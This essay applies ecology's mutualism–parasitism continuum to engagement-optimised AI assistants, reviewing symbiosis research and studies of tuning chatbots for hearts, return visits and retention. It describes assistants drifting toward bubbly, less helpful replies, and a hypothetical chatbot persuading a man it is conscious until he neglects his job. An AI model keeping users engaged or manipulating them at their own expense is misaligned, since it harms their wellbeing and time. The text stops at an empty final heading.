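# The mutualism–parasitism continuum as a model for engagement-optimised AI assistants

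## How biologists classify relationships, and what an engagement-optimised assistant is

The mutualism–parasitism continuum is a scale in ecology for how two species that live together affect each other. At one end the partners help each other, and at the other a parasite lives at its host's expense. Many ecologists now use this scale instead of the fixed types long found in textbooks, because field studies kept finding that the same pair can be mutualistic or parasitic, depending on conditions. The scale may also fit AI assistants, the chat programs that people use to write, look things up or simply talk. Both the user and the company that runs the assistant usually gain something. But the company can also tune the assistant so that people like it more or use it more, and at some point the user might stop gaining while the company continues to gain. Whether the scale helps describe that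 change depends first on what biologists mean by gaining and losing.

### Net effects and the missing partner

Ecologists classify a relationship by the sign of its net effect (benefits minus costs) on each party. *Emergent feedback between symbiosis form and population dynamics* (Becks, Gaedke and Klauschies, 2025) lists the usual categories. In mutualism, both species gain (+/+). In commensalism, one gains and the net effect on the other is neutral (+/0). In exploitation, which includes predation as well as parasitism, one gains and the other loses (+/−). In competition, both lose (−/−).

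Biologists set the zero point for each of these signs at how the organism does without its partner. A stunted plant with fungi on its roots doesn't show that the fungi are harmful, because the plant might have grown even less without them. For plants that feed ants and get protection in return, *Context-dependent outcomes of mutualistic interactions* (Hoeksema and Bruna, 2015) describes one measure, the logarithm of the ratio of mean plant performance with ants to mean performance without them. It is zero when the ants make no difference and negative when the plant would do better alone.

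In principle the comparison has to cover both partners. Hoang, Salguero-Gómez and colleagues (2024), in *The impacts of host association and perturbation on symbiont fitness*, count a relationship as a mutualism when both partners have higher fitness (roughly, survival and reproduction) together than living free. They then tested whether the smaller partner, which lives in or on the host, benefits as researchers tend to assume. Only 11 studies met their criteria, yielding 20 estimates, and overall the association had no significant effect on the smaller partner's fitness. So few estimates cannot show that these organisms gain nothing, but they suggest that some of the benefits listed in textbooks are guesses. With AI assistants, the user's benefit is more likely to be the guess, because a company can see its own gains in its logs and accounts, whereas someone has to measure the user's separately.

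How a species fares when its partner is missing can depend on how long the partner has been gone. *Understanding mutualism when there is adaptation to the partner* (de Mazancourt, Loreau and Dieckmann, 2005) distinguishes the short-term effect of removing a partner from the long-term effect of its absence, which gives the species time to adapt. The two can differ because a species that has lived with a partner for long enough may lose its ability to do well alone. If the partner then disappears, the species suffers, which looks like proof of a benefit but may only reflect evolved dependence.

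The same two comparisons apply to a person using an assistant. The baseline is how the user would have fared without ever taking up the assistant, and the outside option is how the user would fare after quitting today. Someone who has let an assistant write every letter for two years may be worse at writing letters now than at the start, so the assistant looks better against the outside option than against the baseline. The baseline is the right comparison for deciding whether the relationship has harmed the user, but it is harder to observe. De Mazancourt and colleagues conclude that in biology the short-term removal test is the only workable criterion, despite its faults. With people, a trial that gives an assistant to those who have never used one gets closer to the baseline, though such people become harder to find as use spreads.

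### From a grid to a scale

Textbooks usually arrange these signs in a grid, with one box for each combination. Bronstein (1994), in *Conditional outcomes in mutualistic interactions*, objected that the grid is static, whereas relationships in nature change. Partners often give up a lot for each other: a milkweed can put up to 37% of the sugars it makes while flowering into nectar. Each partner therefore does best by giving as little as will still secure the other's service, and Bronstein treats mutualism as mutual exploitation that happens to leave both better off. What each partner gives up and gains varies from place to place and year to year, and the balance varies too. So a pair of species can move along a continuum, and Bronstein calls this "conditionality" when current ecological conditions shift the pair's position in predictable ways.

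Three years later the continuum appeared in the title of a paper on mycorrhizas, the partnerships between fungi and plant roots in which the fungus typically supplies phosphorus and takes sugar. Johnson, Graham and Smith developed *Functioning of mycorrhizal associations along the mutualism–parasitism continuum* (1997) from a 1996 workshop in Berkeley on whether such associations can be parasitic. They proposed that one might call the fungi parasitic whenever the net cost of the association exceeds its net benefits, which could result from the plant's stage of development, the environment or possibly the partners' genes. This definition classifies fungi by function rather than structure, the two terms contrasted in the workshop's title, so fungi with exactly the same anatomy can be classified differently.

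Hoeksema and Bruna define context dependence as a change in the size of one species' effect on the average fitness of another, in response to the physical, biological or genetic setting, provided that both species benefit in at least one setting. Later authors have widely adopted this definition, which makes a change of sign a special case of a change in size. For example, if a plant gains 10 units of fitness from its fungus in poor soil and 2 units in better soil, the fungus's effect is already context-dependent. A loss of 3 units in very rich soil would be a further change of the same kind, although the effect would now be negative.

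Hoeksema and Bruna also restrict context dependence to a single pair of species, so a plant that does worse with a different fungus doesn't count, because it has changed partners. For assistants, this means following one user and one assistant as conditions change, and excluding cases where the user switches to a worse product. An update to the same assistant is harder to classify, but it seems most like genetic variation within one partner, which Hoeksema and Bruna do count as context.

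None of this implies that partnerships commonly become harmful. Six and Klepzig (2021), in *Context Dependency in Bark Beetle-Fungus Mutualisms Revisited*, use the same definition and found that the beetles' mutualisms with fungi vary in size with conditions, but found no evidence that they change sign. They add that many mutualisms have no harmful state, such as by-product mutualisms, in which one party benefits from something the other does anyway. *The continuum concept remains a useful framework for studying mycorrhizal functioning*, as its title suggests, defends the idea against studies that seemed to cast doubt on it. Smith and Smith (2013), one of whom co-wrote the 1997 paper, replied in *How useful is the mutualism-parasitism continuum of arbuscular mycorrhizal functioning?* that they had not questioned the continuum's validity in their own work and that the disagreement came largely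 from a misunderstanding of terms.

### Ratings, hearts and return visits

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. In ordinary speech, "assistant" also covers chatbots that mostly talk. The user interacts with a language model and everything the company (here called the provider) has built around it, such as standing instructions, a memory and an interface.

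A language model first learns to continue text, which does not by itself make it helpful. Providers get much of the rest from human ratings. Paid raters see two responses to the same message and pick the better one, following written guidelines. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any response a score. The usual rule linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

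$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, raters should prefer each response half the time. If one score is a point higher, raters should prefer that response about 73% of the time. The provider then adjusts the assistant in many small steps so that its responses score higher, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It tunes the assistant to raters' preferences, to the extent that the reward model captures them.

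Ordinary users can take the place of paid raters. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that paid experts may not share the priorities of the people who use a product. At Meta, they trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart, which happens for about one message in a thousand. They added this prediction to the existing scores for helpfulness and safety, and tried it at two weights. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher. The assistant's tone became more bubbly, its helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts rose, and its safety scores slipped at both weights. When optimised too strongly for hearts, it began ending responses with "Bye! Sending Love!". This falls well short of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at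 the expense of accuracy or their interests), but it suggests how a model can gain approval without giving better answers.

A heart is still an opinion, while engagement is behaviour, such as time spent, messages sent and days on which the user came back. The two are somewhat correlated, which is partly why Han and colleagues chose hearts. When the share of first-day responses with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This correlation does not show that winning more hearts makes people stay.

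Other teams at Meta have optimised for engagement directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and defines two measures of success. Engagement breadth is the share of periods in a test week in which a user was active, averaged over all users in the group. Engagement depth is the average total use among those who used the product at all. Neither formula includes the user's wellbeing. Depth can also rise because people leave. If five users spend 10 minutes each and five spend 50, depth is 30 minutes, but if the five light users stop using the product, it rises to 50. Breadth would fall in that case, so there is good reason to report both.

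No provider can directly calculate which small change to a model will make people return more often, so the Meta team used proxy measures. Trained annotators chatted with the characters and ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were. The team trained a reward model on these rankings, and trained other models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. After training a new version on these signals, the team gave it to a random group of users for a week while another group kept the old one. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The eighth reduced depth by 2.9% despite very high reward-model scores on user conversations. The score can therefore diverge from actual use, which may itself diverge from benefit to the user. Relying on paid ratings also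 does not keep engagement out of training if the raters are asked to pick the more engaging response.

A provider can optimise an assistant for engagement without retraining the model. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) tuned a mental-health chatbot called Ash by rewriting only its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. In each of eight rounds, AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed new prompts, which real users tried for about 48 hours. The team kept the prompt with the largest gain in next-day retention, or the old prompt if no candidate beat it. Candidates that did worse on tests for safety or sycophancy were excluded first. The raw gains compound to 29.4%, but choosing the highest result each round favours lucky results and inflates that figure. The corrected estimate is 13.2%.

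The company has plausible reasons for using retention. Symptom surveys are a burden and many users drop out of them, while retention is recorded automatically. People who used Ash more also improved more on a standard depression questionnaire, and an app that nobody returns to cannot help anyone. The link between use and improvement is the weakest of these reasons, because people who are getting better may be more likely to keep coming back. Even if use helps on average, the extra visits a new prompt brings in might not help. The prompt tests tracked return visits, conversation problems and user ratings, but not symptoms.

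An assistant is engagement-optimised to the extent that its provider chooses between versions by how much people use them. High engagement alone does not qualify. A more accurate version will probably get more use, but that is a side effect if the provider would have released it anyway. Many products must lie in between, as Ash does with its safety tests. Being engagement-optimised also does not determine whether an assistant benefits or harms its users, since one built for engagement may leave them much better off and one built for accuracy may still harm some of them.

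### When the user loses and the provider gains

Jäger, Schurr and Allhoff (2025), in *From friend to foe and back*, offer a compact way to write the problem down. Their model has a host and a partner, each providing a benefit to the other at a cost to itself:

$$w_H = b_H - c_H b_P \qquad\qquad w_P = b_P - c_P b_H$$

In the model used by Jäger and colleagues, the host's net effect $w_H$ is the benefit it receives, $b_H$, minus the cost of the benefit it provides, $c_H b_P$. The partner's net effect is likewise $w_P = b_P - c_P b_H$. In their standard case, the cost factors $c_H$ and $c_P$ are both 0.6, and $b_P$ is 5. If the partner provides 4 units of benefit, the host nets +1 and the partner +2.6. If the partner provides only 2, the host's net effect falls to −1 and the partner's rises to +3.8. Jäger and colleagues consider only cases in which the partner comes out ahead, so the relationship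 is mutualistic when $w_H$ is positive and parasitic when it is negative.

If the user is the host and, provisionally, the provider is the partner, then $b_H$ is the help the user gets and $b_P$ is what the provider gets from the user, whether money, data or attention. The model holds $b_P$ fixed and lets the service evolve, but tuning for engagement would more naturally raise $b_P$. With the service back at 4 units, raising $b_P$ from 5 to 7 takes the host from +1 to −0.2 and the partner from +2.6 to +4.6. The numbers are arbitrary, but the example shows that a user can fall below zero even when the assistant provides as much as before.

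For AI assistants, the question is under what conditions a given user becomes worse off with a given assistant than without it, while the provider still gains. If the user benefits less than they did last year but is still better off than without the assistant, the relationship remains a mutualism.

Harm is a negative net effect on the user, and it counts as exploitation only when the provider's gain comes from that harm. An assistant that keeps a tired user talking until three in the morning meets this condition if the provider's revenue rises with the minutes. Suppose instead that an assistant gives bad tax advice and the user pays a penalty. If the user then cancels the subscription, both parties lose. If the user keeps paying, the signs may be +/−, which is parasitism by the definition, but the provider earns nothing from the bad advice itself. A rough test is whether the provider would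 earn less without the harm, leaving aside the cost of fixing it. Better tax advice would not reduce the provider's revenue, but letting the user go to bed earlier would. Like the biological classification of parasites, the test does not depend on anyone's intentions.

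## What turns a beneficial partnership harmful in nature

A partnership between two species can turn harmful because conditions change or because one of the partners does. Suppose a farmer fertilises a field, and a fungus that used to feed the plants now takes more from them than it gives. The plants and the fungus haven't changed, so the harm should end when the fertiliser runs out. But if a new strain of the fungus spreads, taking the usual sugar but delivering less phosphorus, waiting for the soil to recover won't help, because the fungus itself has evolved. For someone using an AI assistant, losing a job or moving abroad might cause a reversible shift, while the company retraining the model would be more like an evolved one.

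Animals can also change their behaviour from one day to the next without evolving. *Shifts between cooperation and antagonism driven by individual variation* (2021), a systematic review, suggests that shifts caused by heritable differences are more likely to last than those caused by flexible behaviour. The latter therefore belong with the reversible shifts.

### Two yeasts that feed each other

*Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding Mutualism* (Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that moved a single pair of partners along most of the mutualism–parasitism continuum by changing only their food. The partners were two engineered strains of yeast. One cannot make the amino acid tryptophan but overproduces another, leucine. The other cannot make leucine but overproduces tryptophan. The surplus leaks out of the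 cells, so each strain can live on what its partner releases. The researchers could also add both amino acids to the liquid to control how much the strains needed each other.

Every day the researchers moved a tenth of each culture into fresh liquid, so a strain had to multiply tenfold to maintain its numbers. They compared the population each strain reached alone with the population it reached when grown with its partner. This baseline comparison takes about a week with yeast but is very hard to make for people.

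The researchers always added eight times as much leucine as tryptophan, which is roughly the ratio inside the cells. At 1 micromolar (μM) tryptophan and 8 μM leucine, neither strain could survive alone, but the two persisted together, which is called obligate mutualism. At 8 μM tryptophan and 64 μM leucine, both could survive alone but did better together, which is called facultative mutualism. At 32 μM tryptophan and 256 μM leucine, the leucine-needing strain did about as well as it did alone, but the tryptophan-needing strain had a smaller population than it did alone. This outcome (0/−) is called amensalism.

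Hoek and colleagues explain the change with two equations, one for the density of each strain:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = r_X X\,\frac{Y+a}{Y+a+\kappa}\,(1-X-Y) - \delta X$$

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = r_Y Y\,\frac{\beta X+a}{\beta X+a+\kappa}\,(1-X-Y) - \delta Y$$

Here $X$ is the tryptophan-needing strain, $Y$ is the leucine-needing strain and $a$ is the supply of added amino acids. The fraction in the middle of each equation measures how well a strain's need for its missing amino acid is met. It rises towards 1 as the partner or the added supply increases, and $\kappa$ (0.12) sets how soon it levels off. The term $(1-X-Y)$ is the room left for growth, since both strains use the same sugar and other nutrients. The last term is the loss from daily dilution, with $\delta$ at 0.5. The tryptophan-needing strain grows slightly faster ($r_X$ is 1 and $r_Y$ is 0.925) and gives its partner more than it gets back,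 so $\beta$ is 2.

Solving these equations for the densities at which growth balances dilution gives the following results for three levels of supply:

| Added supply ($a$) | Tryptophan-needing strain, alone → together | Leucine-needing strain, alone → together | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 → 0.14 | 0.03 → 0.17 | Mutualism |
| 0.20 | 0.20 → 0.17 | 0.14 → 0.17 | Parasitism |
| 0.23 | 0.24 → 0.18 | 0.18 → 0.17 | Competition |

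The leucine-needing strain reaches about the same density, 0.17, at all three supply levels. At the lowest, the tryptophan it leaks raises its partner's middle fraction from 0.56 to 0.73. At the highest, the same leak raises it only from 0.66 to 0.77, because cells that already have most of the tryptophan they can use gain little from more. The benefit of having a partner shrinks as the free supply grows, but the harm from sharing sugar with it stays about the same because its density does. Eventually the harm exceeds the benefit, even though neither strain has started to cheat.

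The team then tested 16 concentrations, from no added amino acids up to 200 μM of tryptophan and 1,600 μM of leucine, and found seven regimes in the order the equations predict. At the lowest concentrations the mutualism failed and both strains died out. As concentrations rose, the relationship became obligate mutualism, then passed through a narrow range in which only one strain needed the other to survive, then became facultative mutualism. It then became parasitism, in which the leucine-needing strain gained and the other lost, followed by competition, in which both did worse together but neither disappeared. At the highest concentrations the faster-growing strain drove out the slower one. The amensalism at 32 and 256 μM is on the border between parasitism and competition.

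Hoek and colleagues note that their strains are almost genetically identical and therefore compete for everything except the two amino acids. When they reduced this overlap in the model, mutualism occurred under a wider range of conditions and some of the other regimes disappeared. A person and a software company don't compete for the resources they live on, so an assistant that became less useful to someone would not start to harm them for this reason. Harm would require some other burden that stays constant as the benefit shrinks, and the demand on the user's time is an obvious candidate.

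The equations also leave out part of the burden of helping a partner. In *Orienting the Interaction Compass*, a commentary on the experiment, Pringle (2016) notes that the model includes the burden of overproducing an amino acid only indirectly, through each strain's basic growth rate. The model also predicts that the tryptophan-needing strain will outnumber its partner over a much wider range of concentrations than it actually did. Pringle tentatively suggests that making leucine burdens this strain more when many partners are around to consume it.

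The way a population recovers from a disturbance may indicate which regime it is in. This could be useful where nobody can remove a partner to see what happens, although so far the evidence comes from yeast in plastic wells. Hoek and colleagues started cultures from 48 different mixtures and followed them for several days. In the obligate mutualism at 1 and 8 μM, the ratio of the strains quickly settled near one to one, while their total number changed slowly, and cultures that started too small or too unbalanced died out. At 32 and 256 μM, the total settled quickly, but the ratio was still drifting after five days.

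### Rich soil and scarce parasites

A plant in fertile soil can take up enough phosphorus by itself, so the mycorrhizal fungus on its roots benefits it less. If the plant still gives the fungus as much sugar as it would in poor soil, it may end up worse off than without the fungus.

Whether a fungus benefits its host plant depends partly on which nutrients are plentiful in the soil. Pringle describes North American grasses whose fungi can deliver both phosphorus and nitrogen. The grasses grew larger with the fungi in phosphorus-poor soil, but in nitrogen-poor soil they got no net benefit, even though the fungi increased their nitrogen uptake. The grasses apparently lost more by giving sugar to the fungi than they gained from the extra nitrogen, although the fungi did less harm where nitrogen was scarcer. The amount a partner delivers therefore does not show whether the partnership is beneficial,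 and the same is presumably true of the number of questions an AI assistant answers or emails it drafts.

The stress gradient hypothesis is a broader version of this idea, in which relationships between species become more positive as conditions get harsher. *Global shifts towards positive species interactions with increasing environmental stress*, a meta-analysis of plants, found such shifts across climates and ecosystems, although their size varied. Extremely phosphorus-poor soils are one exception, because mycorrhizas do not improve phosphorus uptake there and some plants grow specialised roots instead.

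Extra nutrients can upset a partnership, but the host isn't always the one that suffers. Shantz, Lemoine and Burkepile (2016), in *Nutrient loading alters the performance of key nutrient exchange mutualisms*, combined studies of plants with their fungi and of corals with the algae that live inside them. In almost every case, the partner that photosynthesises gained from added nutrients at the other's expense. In mycorrhizas, the host plant gains and the fungus loses, as one would expect if well-fed plants hand over less sugar. In corals, the algae photosynthesise, so it is the host that loses.

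In other partnerships, one species protects the other, and the value of that protection depends on how much danger there is. On coral reefs, small cleaner fish eat parasites off the skin of larger fish, called clients, but sometimes also eat their mucus and scales. Cheney and Côté (2005), cited by Hoeksema and Bruna, found that cleaning gobies cheated less in this way where clients carried more parasites. This is probably because of what gobies prefer to eat. *Lack of strategic service provisioning by Pederson's cleaner shrimp* explains that Caribbean gobies prefer parasites to mucus and should eat the client's own tissue only when parasites run short. Cleaner wrasse in the Indo-Pacific prefer mucus, so they have a reason to cheat even when parasites are plentiful.

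A shortage of parasites is therefore enough to make the goby a worse partner, even if its nature stays the same. Hoeksema and Bruna warn that the evidence is correlational, and reefs with few parasites may differ from other reefs in unmeasured ways. A bite of mucus may also harm a client so little that the visit still benefits it.

A parasite can also become helpful when it protects its host from something worse. Water fleas (*Daphnia*) carry a gut parasite that sometimes reduces their reproduction and sometimes increases it. *Context-Dependent Host-Symbiont Interactions* (2021) proposes that the parasite may help by keeping out more dangerous parasites that attack through the gut. If so, water fleas would be better off without it in a clean lake but may benefit from it where worse infections are common.

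### When a partner evolves

New conditions that last long enough can also change the partners. Before their main experiment, Hoek and colleagues grew both yeast strains for seven days with little added food. The adapted strains then grew better than their ancestors when amino acids were scarce and worse when they were abundant. The yeast had evolved within a week, although the experiment was not designed to study evolution.

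A free supply can also favour partners that give less. In simulations, Hoek and colleagues added a type of yeast that produces neither amino acid and so grows faster. It could not invade at intermediate concentrations of the supplied amino acids, but it took over at high ones. Something similar happens with rhizobia, bacteria that supply legumes such as clover with nitrogen in return for sugar. *Context-dependency in a wild legume-rhizobia mutualism* (Elias and Agrawal, 2017) describes how rhizobia evolve to be less cooperative in nitrogen-rich soil, where their hosts reward them less. Removing the extra nitrogen would not immediately bring back the more cooperative bacteria.

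Much of the theory about how harm evolves concerns how a microbe gets from one host to the next. Transmission is vertical when the host's offspring inherit the microbe, and horizontal when the microbe infects unrelated hosts. A microbe that relies on vertical transmission needs its host to reproduce, so harming the host makes the microbe less likely to be passed on. A microbe that spreads easily between unrelated hosts can harm its host and still spread.

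In a made-up example, a mutant microbe reduces its host's offspring by 10% but infects 20% more unrelated hosts. If 90% of the ordinary microbe's new hosts are offspring of its current hosts, the mutant gains 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.93 times as many new hosts as the ordinary microbe, and it dies out. If only 10% are offspring, the mutant gains 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.17 times as many, and it spreads. A company that can cheaply replace the customers it loses is in a somewhat similar position to the microbe that spreads among unrelated hosts.

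Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016) tested this theory in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*. M13 is a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and it reproduces without killing them. It spreads both to daughter cells, which inherit it, and to other cells, which free virus particles can infect. To the team's surprise, infected bacteria grew faster and reached higher densities than uninfected ones in the small wells used for the experiment, so the virus was a mutualist in that setting from the start.

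They then let the virus evolve through 20 daily transfers, with 18 populations in each of four treatments. The treatments differed in the share of bacteria at each transfer that were fresh, uninfected and of the original strain: none, about 1%, about half or all. In the last treatment, they separated the virus from its old hosts every day, so it always had to infect new ones. According to the theory, this virus should have become the most harmful.

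The evolved virus showed no sign of harming its host. When Shapiro and colleagues put it into bacteria of the original strain, their growth did not differ significantly from that of uninfected bacteria or bacteria carrying the original virus, so it is unclear whether the virus kept its benefit. Infected bacteria improved most in the 1% treatment, the only one in which they ended up growing significantly faster than the original infected bacteria. This agrees with newer theory, in which occasional horizontal transmission speeds up the evolution of mutualism if whatever helps the virus spread also helps the host. Shapiro and colleagues had no direct evidence of such a link.

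In the treatments where none, few or half of the hosts were new, the bacteria could evolve alongside the virus, and by the end they were growing well. But when the team moved the viruses from these treatments into the original strain, its density fell below that of uninfected bacteria. The viruses had become parasites of the strain their hosts had evolved from over the previous 20 days. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that the evolving bacteria had come to tolerate the virus, which allowed it to acquire traits that hurt any host without that tolerance.

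The researchers could not test how the evolved bacteria would have fared without their virus, because the drug most likely to cure them would also have removed a piece of DNA they needed to grow. The infected populations did grow faster than bacteria that had evolved without the virus, though not to higher densities. This is some evidence that the virus had become beneficial, but it doesn't rule out that some of the bacteria had only evolved to tolerate a harmful virus.

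Inheritance alone also often failed to preserve a useful partner. The virus disappeared from 15 of the 18 populations that received no new hosts. Dividing cells split their copies of the virus unevenly, so some daughter cells get none. In a simulation by Shapiro and colleagues, a beneficial virus could vanish this way even when cells retained it more than 90% of the time.

Shapiro and colleagues conclude that their results undermine the idea that partnerships evolve along a continuum, because a relationship may jump from one state to another when the environment changes or the virus encounters an unfamiliar host. This is a fair objection to expecting gradual change with plenty of warning. It is a weaker objection to using the continuum as a scale, which only orders the possible outcomes and doesn't specify how fast a pair can move between them.

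### How mutualisms end, and how often

A mutualism can end in other ways besides one partner becoming a parasite. Sachs and Simms (2006), in *Pathways to mutualism breakdown*, considered two, in which a partner leaves to live independently or the partners die out. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) adds a third, in which a species switches to new partners. Several plant lineages did this during the Jurassic and Late Cretaceous, replacing the fungi their ancestors had depended on with newly evolved kinds.

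Mutualists seem to leave partnerships more often than they turn parasitic. In evolutionary family trees, Sachs and Simms found relatively few parasites descended from mutualists, but they found returns to independent life in many different groups. Some bacteria that once lived with ants, for instance, have gone back to living without them. Animals can also become less dependent on a partnership without evolving. In *To clean or not to clean*, Dunkley, Ward and colleagues (2020) studied cleaner wrasse in a Great Barrier Reef lagoon that the tide regularly cuts off. Dedicated cleaners normally get all their food from the fish they clean, but both adults and juveniles in this lagoon cleaned only part-time and also pecked at coral.

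The broadest evidence on reversible shifts is a meta-analysis by Chamberlain and colleagues (2014) of 247 published studies of mutualism, competition and predation. According to Hoeksema and Bruna, it measured how much the size of an effect varied between contexts, relative to its average, and whether the effect changed sign. Effect size varied about equally across the three types of relationship. Mutualisms were the most likely to change sign and predation the least, although mutualism and competition did not differ much. Place and physical conditions made the most difference, and the presence or absence of a third species made the least.

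None of this shows what share of mutualisms in nature turn harmful. Researchers presumably study context dependence where they expect to find it, and the laboratory studies, where they can make conditions as extreme as they like, showed the most variation. The evidence is also uneven. Hoeksema and Bruna count thousands of experiments on mycorrhizas but surprisingly few that test how context affects cleaner fish or plant-guarding ants. According to *Addressing context dependence in ecology*, confounding factors, statistical problems and differences in method can all make a relationship look as if it depends on context when it doesn't, so some of the variation may not be real.

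In *Parasitism, Commensalism, and Mutualism*, Leung (2008) reviews how the outcomes of partnerships vary with circumstances, and stresses how easily they switch in response to "even the slightest environmental change". In *Mutualisms are not on the verge of breakdown*, Frederickson (2017) disputes the idea that cheaters are always about to bring mutualisms down. They can both be right, because a partnership's outcomes can vary without the partnership collapsing. A plant may do badly with its fungus in one field and well in the next, and still belong to a partnership that has lasted for over 400 million years.

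The argument that mutualisms are fragile is based on the fact that helping uses resources. If a partner can get the same reward while helping less, natural selection should favour helping less, and the mutualism should eventually collapse. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* calls breakdown "ever likely" for this reason. Many biologists have therefore looked for mechanisms that keep mutualisms stable, such as the ability to punish or avoid bad partners.

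Good evidence of successful cheating is hard to find. In *Cheaters must prosper* (2015), Jones and colleagues propose defining a cheat as a partner that does better than average by making the other do worse than average. They found many reports of poor partners but very little fitness data showing that any of them met this definition. A fungus that delivers little phosphorus, for example, may be weak rather than cheating. Even real cheating does not have to end a mutualism. *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* notes that honest partners and cheaters can coexist over long evolutionary periods.

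Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model*, question whether helping is always expensive in the first place. In their computer model, a plant and a fungus both need carbon and phosphorus. The plant is good at gathering carbon and the fungus at gathering phosphorus. They trade and grow over ten steps, and at each step whichever element is scarcer limits growth:

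$$X_{n+1} = X_n + \min\big(\alpha X_n + \varepsilon Y_n,\ (1-\gamma)X_n\big)$$

$$Y_{n+1} = Y_n + \min\big((1-\varepsilon)Y_n,\ \beta Y_n + \gamma X_n\big)$$

The plant and the fungus have sizes $X$ and $Y$. The plant gathers phosphorus with efficiency $\alpha$, the fungus gathers carbon with efficiency $\beta$, and they give away shares $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ of the resource each gathers best. Suppose both efficiencies are 0.2 and the partners are the same size. Without trade, each grows by 20% in a step. If each gives away 40%, both grow by 60%. If the plant kept all its carbon, it would still grow by only 60% in that step, because phosphorus limits its growth. The fungus would grow by only 20%, so it would have less phosphorus to offer in the next step than if the plant had shared its carbon.

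Grasso and colleagues let the trading shares evolve for up to 2,000 generations under 231 combinations of the two efficiencies. They deliberately left out any way to choose or punish partners. Stable mutualism was possible in 66% of the combinations, including all those in which both efficiencies were 75% or lower. In another 8%, the stable state straddled the boundary between mutualism and parasitism. No combination had a purely parasitic stable state. Many populations passed through a parasitic phase, but most of these were evolving towards mutualism.

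When either efficiency was 95% or more, the partners hardly needed each other, so no arrangement lasted and at least one partner died out. Even in more favourable combinations, some populations started taking from each other instead of giving. The plant that took the most carbon then did better than other plants, because a weakened fungus could take less phosphorus in return. The fungi were under the same pressure, and the damage escalated until one or both populations died out.

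The percentages describe combinations in a model and are not an estimate for real plants. The model also ties each plant to a single fungus for life, which probably favours cooperation because neither can escape the consequences of weakening the other. Real plants and fungi often have several partners at once, which might make exploitation more advantageous. However, Grasso and colleagues suggest that some of the extinctions might have been avoided if a plant or fungus could have left a harmful partner.

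## Who the partners are when a person uses an assistant

In a mycorrhiza, the same fungus delivers the phosphorus, takes the sugar and multiplies when the exchange goes well. With an AI assistant, these roles are split. A model writes the replies, a company receives the money, and what multiplies, if anything, may be text that people copy from one chat into another. The user is clearly the host, but different authors have treated the company, the model or the text as the partner.

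The choice of partner can change how a single case is classified. Suppose a chatbot convinces a man that it is conscious and that he must tell the world. He neglects his job, posts its messages on every forum he can find and eventually sues the company that runs it. If the company is the partner, both parties have lost, which biologists would class as competition. If the message is the partner, the relationship is parasitic, because the message has gained hundreds of readers at his expense.

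### The company behind the product

In *Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?* (2025), the philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks describe smartphones as external to the mind, symbiotic with it and sometimes parasitic on it. They reject the view of some philosophers that a smartphone is part of its owner's mind, much like a notebook that someone uses in place of memory. In the abstract, they contrast phones with notebooks, maps and Scrabble racks, which nobody designs to manipulate their users. They add that a phone's activity partly reflects the goals of the companies that made it and its apps (quoted in Downes 2025).

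In a summary of the paper that ScienceAlert republished, Brown and Brooks describe a shift along the continuum. The relationship between people and their phones began as a mutualism, because phones helped people stay in touch, find their way and look things up. As phones became hard to live without, some of the most popular apps came to serve their makers and advertisers more than their users. The apps keep people scrolling, and the companies use data on that scrolling to hold attention better. This resembles an evolved shift more than one caused by a change in conditions, because the companies rewrote the apps.

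The argument is stronger on who gains than on whether the user loses. Brown and Brooks define a parasite as a species that benefits from a close relationship while its host bears a cost. Taken literally, this definition would include most mutualists, because a plant also bears a cost when it feeds sugar to a helpful fungus. Brown and Brooks list lost sleep, weaker offline relationships and mood disorders as costs, but they don't weigh these against what phones do for people. Brown told ANU Reporter, her university's magazine, that phones greatly benefit people with disabilities or diabetes. Her claim in ANU's *Smartphones* (2025) is also more modest than the word "parasite" suggests, because she says that users and phones resemble hosts and parasites "at least some of the time".

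The phone itself gains nothing from being picked up, even though the title blames it, so in the analogy it is closer to a louse's mouthparts than to the louse. Brown makes the same point when she limits the blame to some of the apps and names the companies and advertisers whose interests they serve.

Brown and Brooks also use biology to consider how users could respond to exploitation. On the Great Barrier Reef, a fish that gets bitten by a cleaner wrasse may chase it or stop visiting. A phone user would likewise have to notice the exploitation and then withdraw. Noticing is difficult because the other party is a company that knows far more about its users than they know about it, and companies don't advertise how they hold people's attention. Withdrawing is difficult because a person who puts the phone away may lose access to a bank account or government services. Brown and Brooks conclude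 that individual choice is not a reliable remedy and favour collective measures, such as Australia's ban on under-age social media use and limits on addictive features.

By the same reasoning, the provider would be the partner of someone who uses an AI assistant. This applies only partly, because many assistants are sold by subscription and do not depend on advertising. Brown leaves open whether AI tools are making people "dumber" or freeing their minds for other tasks.

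### The model

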